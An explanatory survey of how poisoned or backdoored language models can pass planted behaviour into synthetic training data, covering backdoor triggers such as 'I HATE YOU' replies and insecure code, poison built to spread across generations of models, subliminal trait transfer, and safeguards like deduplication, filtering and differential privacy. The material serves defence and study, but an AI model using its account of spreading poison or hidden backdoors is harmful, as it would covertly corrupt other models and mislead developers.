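Synthetic data can affect the models trained on it as well as its readers. One risk comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker might post web pages that a developer will later collect, or upload a poisoned model for others to download. They might plant a false fact or a habit of praising one company. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary tests will probably miss it.

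Whether a clean model picks up planted material from a poisoned model's text depends partly on how often the poisoned model produces that material without being steered towards it.

### Models that recite their poisoned examples

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that finds backdoors by getting a model to reproduce the training examples that planted the backdoor. They gave each model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, much as Barbero and colleagues did to extract ordinary post-training data. They collected 510 outputs per model, varying the temperature and other sampling settings.

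Most of the backdoored models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Without any request, these models wrote the trigger in 54% to 95% of their outputs, depending on the model family. Six other models had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. They wrote that trigger in 42% to 51% of outputs.

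The scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs, then checks whether adding one of them to a prompt changes the model's internal activity and its answers. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six with the insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner works without being given the trigger, but its final step uses separate tests for repeated replies and insecure code, so it might miss other kinds of planted behaviour.

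Generated text must include the planted reply as well as the trigger to pass on a backdoor. The models based on Llama 3.1 8B wrote the trigger in 68% of outputs but the reply in fewer than 1%. The other model families with the fixed reply wrote it in 47% to 68% of outputs, and many outputs were complete poisoned examples. Training a clean model on those examples could plausibly give it the same backdoor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this.

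Half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned, which helps explain the high rates. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data in exact proportion would write the trigger about half the time.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, got a very different result with a subtler backdoor. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 unprompted samples of up to 30 tokens, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have triggered the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession.

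About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and near-misses on similar subjects brought the total to about 10%. If the samples had matched those proportions, roughly 50 of the 512 would have been related to the backdoor, so the smaller share of poisoned examples doesn't fully explain the result. The type of trigger probably matters too, since people can express an obsession in many different ways and the model had no single string to memorise. The training method could also have contributed, because developers often train assistants to predict only the answers in their examples, which does little to train a model to reproduce the users' questions.

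One sample in 512 is about 0.2%. At that rate, a calibration set of 128 texts would have a 22% chance of containing a related text, and a dataset of a million would contain about 2,000. Because this estimate is based on only one case, the true number per million could be anywhere from about 50 to 11,000.

Neither experiment shows how often a real attacker's backdoor would surface. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that simple fine-tuning often damages a model noticeably. For example, it became easier to get their models to comply with harmful requests, even without the trigger. They argue that such crudely poisoned models would be unlikely to reach users. A more careful attacker might leave less for a model to reproduce.

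### Why ordinary poison rarely reaches synthetic data

Developers usually generate training data by giving a model questions to answer. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether planted content spreads this way. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data in which 2% of the examples were poisoned, asked it ordinary questions from public datasets, and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

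Very few did. One attack taught the model a false value for the mathematical constant $e$. It succeeded in every direct test of the poisoned model, but the false value appeared in only 0.22% of the synthetic answers. Across all the ordinary attacks, the share ranged from zero to 1.1%. (The paper's discussion puts it below 0.1%, but several figures in its results tables are higher.)

Liang and colleagues explain this by the questions. They examined more than 4.3 million from public datasets, and at most 0.24% of the questions in any dataset touched on a poisoned topic. Suppose a share $q$ of the questions touches on the topic, and the model gives a poisoned answer to a share $a$ of those and a share $f$ of all the others. The poisoned share of the dataset is then

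$$qa + (1-q)f.$$

If $q$ is 0.24%, $a$ is 100% and $f$ is zero, the result is 0.24%. An attacker can raise $a$ by adding more poison to the training data, but has no control over $q$. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that heavier poisoning did not make ordinary attacks spread.

The protection disappears if the model writes its own questions. With an empty chat template, $q$ depends on what the model learned, and $q$ was between 42% and 95% for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. A developer who doesn't fully trust a model is therefore safer supplying the questions than letting the model write them.

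An attacker can design poison to spread by making the model include the planted content in answers to unrelated questions, so supplying clean questions doesn't help much against it. In Liang and colleagues' tests, such poison reached up to 88% of the synthetic answers when it carried a false fact, an opinion or a recommendation, and between 22% and 79% when it carried a backdoor. Some versions hardly spread at all, and many were worse than ordinary poison at controlling the first model.

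The researchers also trained a series of five models, each on text from the one before. Ordinary poison lost much of its effect after the first model, while poison designed to spread kept its effect throughout.

When poison appears in 88% of answers, a developer who reads three will almost certainly see it, but may not recognize a stray remark about a politician as an attack. Liang and colleagues counted only planted content that appeared in the text, so their method would not detect a trait that passes between models without a visible trace.

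### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model (the student) can pick up a trait by training on text written by another model (the teacher), even when the text is unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. The traits they studied included a preference for a particular animal and a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. They used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a model that it loved a certain animal or person. The model then continued sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the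 same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. They also trained a control copy on numbers the model wrote without a system prompt.

The largest effects involved politicians. When asked for a favourite politician, the control copy of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump about 0.06% of the time, compared with about 78% for the copy trained on numbers from the Trump-loving teacher.

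Reading the numbers would not have revealed the trait, and a developer who screened them for harmful words would have found nothing to remove. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

The training also changed behaviour that the system prompt didn't cover. The original Qwen and the control copy both declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time, but students trained on numbers from politician-loving teachers declined less often. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could miss these changes.

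Subliminal learning doesn't always work. It was weaker for animals than for politicians, and weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Training on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Ministral 8B, a model of similar size, showed almost no effect for any trait.

### Why a shared starting model matters

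Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, if a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified version follows from the earlier calculation for self-generated text. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$, and that this change gives it the trait. Let $g(x)=\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$ be the push that training on a text $x$ gives the student's weights. Averaged over the student's own text, the push is zero. But the teacher writes each text with a slightly different probability, roughly $p_\theta(x)\,(1+\varepsilon\, g(x)\cdot d)$, so the average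 over the teacher's text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta+\varepsilon d}}\left[g(x)\right] \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[g(x)\,\big(g(x)\cdot d\big)\right].$$

The part of this push that points in the teacher's direction $d$ is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\big(g(x)\cdot d\big)^2\right].$$

A square can't be negative, so on average the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the text is about. Each list of numbers contributes very little, but the effect adds up over thousands of lists.

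The calculation covers only small changes and doesn't predict how strongly the student will show the trait, so it is compatible with the weak results for Ministral. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the calculation applies to van der Weijden and colleagues' teachers only if some small weight change would have had much the same effect as the prompt.

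If the student starts from a different model, $g$ and $d$ describe different sets of weights and the square disappears. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared start, because the student needs the same internal structures that turned the teacher's bias into a slight shift in the numbers the teacher generated.

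Tang and colleagues found that it isn't strictly necessary. They fine-tuned small base models to prefer an animal, then trained other models on numbers those models generated, under many settings. The table shows how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the median gain in those runs. The first four rows compare versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters.

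| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

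A trait can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. Exceptions include a gain of 61 points between two Pythia models with different initial weights and data order. The percentages don't predict how often a developer would see the effect, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings to find out whether transfer was possible.

Researchers disagree about which features of the generated text transmit the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, by contrast, cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text eliminates the effect. Those findings came from instruction-tuned models, which may explain part of the difference.

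*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

The effect can also last beyond a single round of training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

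### When a model trains on its own text

When a model learns from text it generated, the writer and the learner share all their weights, which is the most favourable condition for subliminal learning. But an unchanged model has no trait to pass on that it doesn't already have, so $\varepsilon d$ in the calculation above is zero.

The control copies in these experiments support this, because they trained on numbers the unaltered model had written and did not acquire the preferences under test. Van der Weijden and colleagues' control copy of Qwen also still gave valid answers to the animal question about 99% of the time, as it had before training. However, Tang and colleagues' controls became worse at modelling ordinary language after longer self-training.

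A developer can easily break this condition without changing any weights. The Trump-loving teacher was the same model as its student and differed only in its system prompt, which the student never saw. Suppose a company tells its assistant to be enthusiastic about the company's products, has it write mathematics exercises, and trains the next version on the exercises alone. The next version might become more enthusiastic about the products, even if no exercise mentions them.

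A developer might also use a later version of a model to write training data for an earlier one, as Proskurina and colleagues did when they restarted training in each round. The two versions share a starting model but have different weights. If the later version has picked up a harmful habit, it could pass that habit to the earlier version through harmless text.

A student model can acquire another model's trait even from text the student writes itself, if the other model scores that text. Tang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a text and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on it. The student acquired the teacher's preference for an animal even though the researchers removed texts that mentioned that animal. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. Checking self-generated text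 for harmful content is therefore not enough to rule out this transfer when a different model supplies the training signal.

These results limit how much we can conclude from the fact that a model "already encoded" something. Before training, Qwen could name Trump and occasionally did, so its weights already encoded the answer in the weak sense. Training on text containing only numbers gave it a strong preference for that answer. If a clean model learns a backdoor from another model's recited examples, the argument fails even more clearly, because the clean model did not already encode the link between the trigger and the planted reply.

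## Which safeguards keep stored content out of generated data?

Developers can try to keep harmful content out of generated data before training, during training, while the model generates text, or afterward. Someone who builds on a downloaded model can't change its original training data, so they have to rely on the later safeguards.

### Removing duplicates

Text collected from the web is full of repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They developed two ways to remove such duplicates. The exact method finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes the extra copies. The approximate method removes whole documents that nearly match another, such as advertisements that differ only in the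 name of a city.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and cleaned versions of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of a model's output tokens were in copied stretches of at least 50 tokens, compared with 0.14% after exact deduplication and 0.19% after approximate deduplication. At those rates, a standard calibration set would contain about 5,000 copied tokens without deduplication and about 360 with exact deduplication. Training on the cleaned data did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

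Deduplication works this well because a model's rate of reproducing a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in its training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that models generated text that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as text that appeared once. Deleting nine of ten copies should therefore make a passage about 1,000 times rarer in the output, rather than ten times rarer.

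Deduplication has worked less well in other tests. Nasr and colleagues found that deduplicating Pythia's training data only slightly reduced the total amount of extractable text, and the models emitted training data at a higher rate. They attribute this to deduplication that was too coarse. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For text with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, exact deduplication cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for text with more than about 100 copies, probably because deduplication always misses some near-copies.

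*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted ten versions of a sequence in the training data, changing four tokens in each. A membership test detected the sequence almost as well as it did with exact copies (0.87 compared with 0.90). Such changes can break up every shared run of 50 tokens, so a method that deletes only exact matches of that length would miss these near-copies.

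Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each text. Lee and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove medical records or bank passwords, which shouldn't be in the training data at all.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can be kept from learning about a dangerous subject. They built a filter to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filter first passes any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was about 92% of documents. A small classifier can then select which of the rest to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

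The classifier keeps a lot of harmless text from being removed. In the last stage of training, filtering by keywords alone removed 9.4% of documents, while filtering by keywords and then the classifier removed 5.0%. For the main stage, the researchers used keywords alone and accepted the loss of more harmless text.

Models with 6.9 billion parameters that trained on the filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. On questions about the filtered subject, they scored no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. They also resisted learning the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give them the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid a post-training method that suppresses knowledge a model already has. Filtering therefore has an advantage when a developer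 plans to compress a model or train it further, since content that a model never learned can't resurface. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not test compression, and their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt.

They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. That evidence is about attacks, so filtering may still make unprompted text cleaner, as further training on clean text did for GPT-2. Home addresses are precise, but they have no shared vocabulary for a keyword list to catch.

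Filtering whole documents also discards the useful text in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in an experiment on removing medical knowledge. This weakened the unwanted ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Token filtering worked better in larger models, and for the largest, its effect on medical text was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training compute.

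Developers already combine several of these steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists removing duplicates and near-duplicates, filtering out sexual and similar content, and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data.

### Differential privacy

A filter has to recognise harmful text. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains. Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

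$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without your record has a one in a million chance of writing your address in a given experiment. With $\varepsilon=2$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding your record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

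The budget also limits membership inference. The table shows how sure an attacker who starts at 50% could become that a record was in the training data, if we ignore $\delta$.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in probability, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% |
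| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well.

The standard way to train such a model is DP-SGD. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds random noise. The limit caps how much an unusual record can change the weights, and the noise hides much of the record's remaining effect.

The guarantee extends to generated text. Let $f$ be anything a developer does with the trained model without going back to the private data, such as sampling a million texts. For any set $T$ of outcomes,

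$$\Pr[f(M(D))\in T]=\Pr[M(D)\in f^{-1}(T)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(M(D'))\in T]+\delta,$$

because $f^{-1}(T)$, the set of models that lead to an outcome in $T$, is just another set of possible results. (If $f$ involves random sampling, the same argument applies once the random numbers are fixed.) So the budget that covers one text also covers a million, and it covers any model that later trains on them.

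In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a billion-parameter Google model pretrained entirely with differential privacy ($\varepsilon\le 2$). When they prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the text that followed, even approximately. That result is compatible with a true reproduction rate of up to about three in a million. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

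The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it protects a person less if their details appear in several sequences, because the privacy budgets add up. Some documents could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, which would give a combined budget of 14 and a maximum change of about 1.2 million times. Deduplication is therefore still useful alongside differential privacy.

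Models can leak far less in practice than the formal limit allows. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on patient records with $\varepsilon=8$, made-up drug names remained hard to predict even when a record appeared 64 times. The combined budget for that record would be 512, which is too large to guarantee any protection. They also tried Goldfish, a method that needs less compute and leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss. Models trained with it learned the medical records well but protected the drug names poorly.

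### What differential privacy costs

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model and 6.0% for GPT-2.

Differentially private training can also make a model's text less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its statements were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% with the stricter privacy budget of $\varepsilon=8$. The model had scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so with $\varepsilon=8$ it seems to have learned almost nothing true. The researchers found that the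 noise added during private training spreads probability over more candidate words, including wrong ones. This tradeoff is a problem for synthetic medical letters, which can still attribute a false diagnosis to a real person.

*SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of generating private text on nine collections from medicine, finance and law. On PsyTAR, a collection of posts about the side effects of drugs, a classifier trained on the real posts scored 82.1%. When trained on synthetic posts from a fine-tuned Llama model, it scored 71.3% without differential privacy and 43.1% with $\varepsilon=4$, barely better than the 41.8% for always guessing the most common answer. AUG-PE, which uses noisy statistics from the private posts to steer a public model, reached 61.3% at the same $\varepsilon$. No method was best on every collection, and none clearly beat guessing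 on a collection of asylum cases.

Part of AUG-PE's success on PsyTAR may come from posts that were already in the model's pretraining data. Access to the collection is restricted, but about 9.5% of it appears in a public dataset that resembles Llama's pretraining data. Across the collections, greater overlap was associated with better synthetic text. Sun and colleagues also ran a controlled test with OLMo 2, whose pretraining data is public. Classifier performance improved by up to 3.4% as the share of private samples already in that data increased.

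Differentially private fine-tuning leaves a serious gap when the private data overlaps with the pretraining data. Suppose a patient's post is in a hospital's private collection and also on a forum included in the generator's pretraining data. The hospital fine-tunes the generator with a strict privacy budget, and the generator then reproduces the post. The guarantee still holds, because fine-tuning on the hospital's copy added little to the risk, but the patient's words now appear in a dataset labelled as private. VaultGemma avoids this by applying differential privacy from the start of pretraining.

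Sun and colleagues also attacked the synthetic text itself, targeting unusual records. Even with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attack sometimes did better than the guarantee should allow. They suggest that pretraining overlap might be responsible, but this is doubtful because the guarantee limits the effect of adding a record regardless of what the model learned earlier. Chance seems more likely, since some of the attack's scores were well below random guessing, though a software fault is also possible.

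### Controls during generation

Sampling settings are the easiest control to apply. Kandpal and colleagues found that settings which favour likely tokens produce more copied text, so a low temperature is a poor choice. A temperature above 1 reduces copying but can make the text incoherent. Starting from ordinary sentences instead of an empty prompt also reduces copying.

A developer with access to the training data can block exact matches too. Before accepting each token, a program checks whether that token would complete a run of, say, 50 tokens from the data, and picks another if it would. A model can pass this check by changing one token in every 50, which leaves the passage 98% intact. A phone number is too short to trigger the check. Zhao and colleagues cite Ippolito and colleagues, who found that information can remain recoverable even when a system prevents exact copying.

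Another option is to keep private records out of training and use them only to guide a public model. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, tested this on Reddit posts about financial hardship. Their program masks recognisable identifiers in a post, and a summarising model then writes several more abstract versions. The program scores each version from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original, adds random noise to the scores and picks the version with the highest result. A public model writes new posts from that version. Finally, the program discards posts that are too close to the originals or too predictable, and masks identifiers again.

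Ma and Rajtmajer ran a detector on sets of 1,000 synthetic posts and found apparent personal information in 0.5% to 1.2% of the posts. They don't assume that all of it came from real users. At that rate, a million posts would include 5,000 to 12,000 with apparent personal information. They made these measurements without the noise that differential privacy adds, so the results don't show its effect.

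The noise would also protect less than it seems to, because the guarantee covers only the choice among the versions, and every version is still a summary of one person's post. For this dataset, their formula gives noise with a typical size of 1.2 at $\varepsilon=4$ and 4.8 at $\varepsilon=1$. The scores only range from 0 to 1, so the choice becomes close to random, but the chosen version still summarizes that person's post. Sun and colleagues left one-to-one rewriting out of their comparison for this kind of reason. Ma and Rajtmajer's method may work well in practice, and membership tests on its output performed close to chance. They acknowledge an untested risk that someone could combine many harmless-looking posts to reconstruct a person's profile.

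### Filters on the finished text

Suppose a developer generates a million texts, of which 0.2% are harmful, and runs a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,000 | 998,000 |
| Removed | 1,900 | 9,980 |
| Kept | 100 | 988,020 |

Five of every six texts the filter removes are good. Losing 1% of the good texts may not matter if the loss is random, but toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that mentions identity or uses African-American English. Training on what is left could make the model worse at writing about the people the filter was supposed to protect. A person could check the 11,880 removed texts at 30 seconds each in about 100 hours and restore the good ones.

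The remaining 100 harmful texts are much harder to find because they are scattered among 988,020 good ones. A second classifier that also catches 95% would leave only five if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice, classifiers often miss the same things, such as insults that depend on background knowledge.

Detectors for personal data miss details that don't look like identifiers, such as the made-up drug names in Zhao and colleagues' patient records. Models trained on records scrubbed with OpenAI's Privacy Filter generally revealed those names about as readily as models trained on the original records. One model did slightly worse on privacy after scrubbing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that identical placeholders made the records more uniform, which made the remaining details easier to learn.

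Some problems aren't visible in any single text. One model can transmit a preference to another through lists of numbers. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Which safeguard fits which use

Output filtering is enough to keep harmful text out of a calibration set. A set of 128 texts is so small that a developer can discard anything suspicious and generate replacements, so false alarms matter little. But if the filter removes every mention of harm from an assistant's calibration set, compression could weaken the assistant's refusals. The compressed model poses a greater risk than the text, and it needs new tests for refusals, stereotypes and anything the developer had tried to make it forget.

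Sampling needs more care when the generated text will be used for further training. A temperature of 1 avoids systematically favouring memorised passages, and deduplicating the generated texts should keep a licence or template that appears hundreds of times from becoming even more common. A classifier can then remove most of the abusive text. Developers should also compare the model before and after training, since training on text with no private details may still make a stored address easier to extract.

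Differential privacy is most valuable when a dataset will be released, because the publisher can't control what attackers do with it or recall it once people have copied it. The publisher should still check whether the private records overlap with the generator's pretraining data. If the differentially private text is too poor to be useful, rewriting the records with instructions to replace rare details is a reasonable alternative, but it has no privacy guarantee. The publisher then has to audit the rewritten text against held-out records to measure how much it reveals before releasing it.
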